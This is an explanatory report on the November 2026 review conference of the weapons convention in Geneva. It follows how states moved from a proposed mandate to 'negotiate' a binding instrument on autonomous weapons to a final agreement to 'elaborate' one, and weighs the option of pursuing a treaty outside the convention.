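The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Support was broad. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. A year earlier, the UN General Assembly had passed *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The resolution called for completing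 the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

However, the convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). A United Nations document (2025) contains the previous mandate, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the source for the final night's wording.

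| Text | The expert group's task |
| --- | --- |
| Previous mandate | "Consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument |
| Proposal at about 2:00 on 21 November | "Negotiate" an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Final agreement | "Elaborate" an instrument |

Russia reportedly refused to accept both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold's article is on a site run by Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and relies partly on delegates' hallway remarks. But Jurist and ABC News also report that states did not commit to binding rules. Jurist adds that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia considered existing law sufficient.

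The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after that whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government called the agreement a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Drafting a whole instrument is more ambitious than listing its possible elements, but Russia or the United States can still prevent the instrument from becoming binding.

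Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Løvold favours this route, while South Africa warned in September that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen divisions. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. Members may also leave when they feel threatened, as in 2025, when five European countries that border Russia gave notice of withdrawal from the mine treaty.
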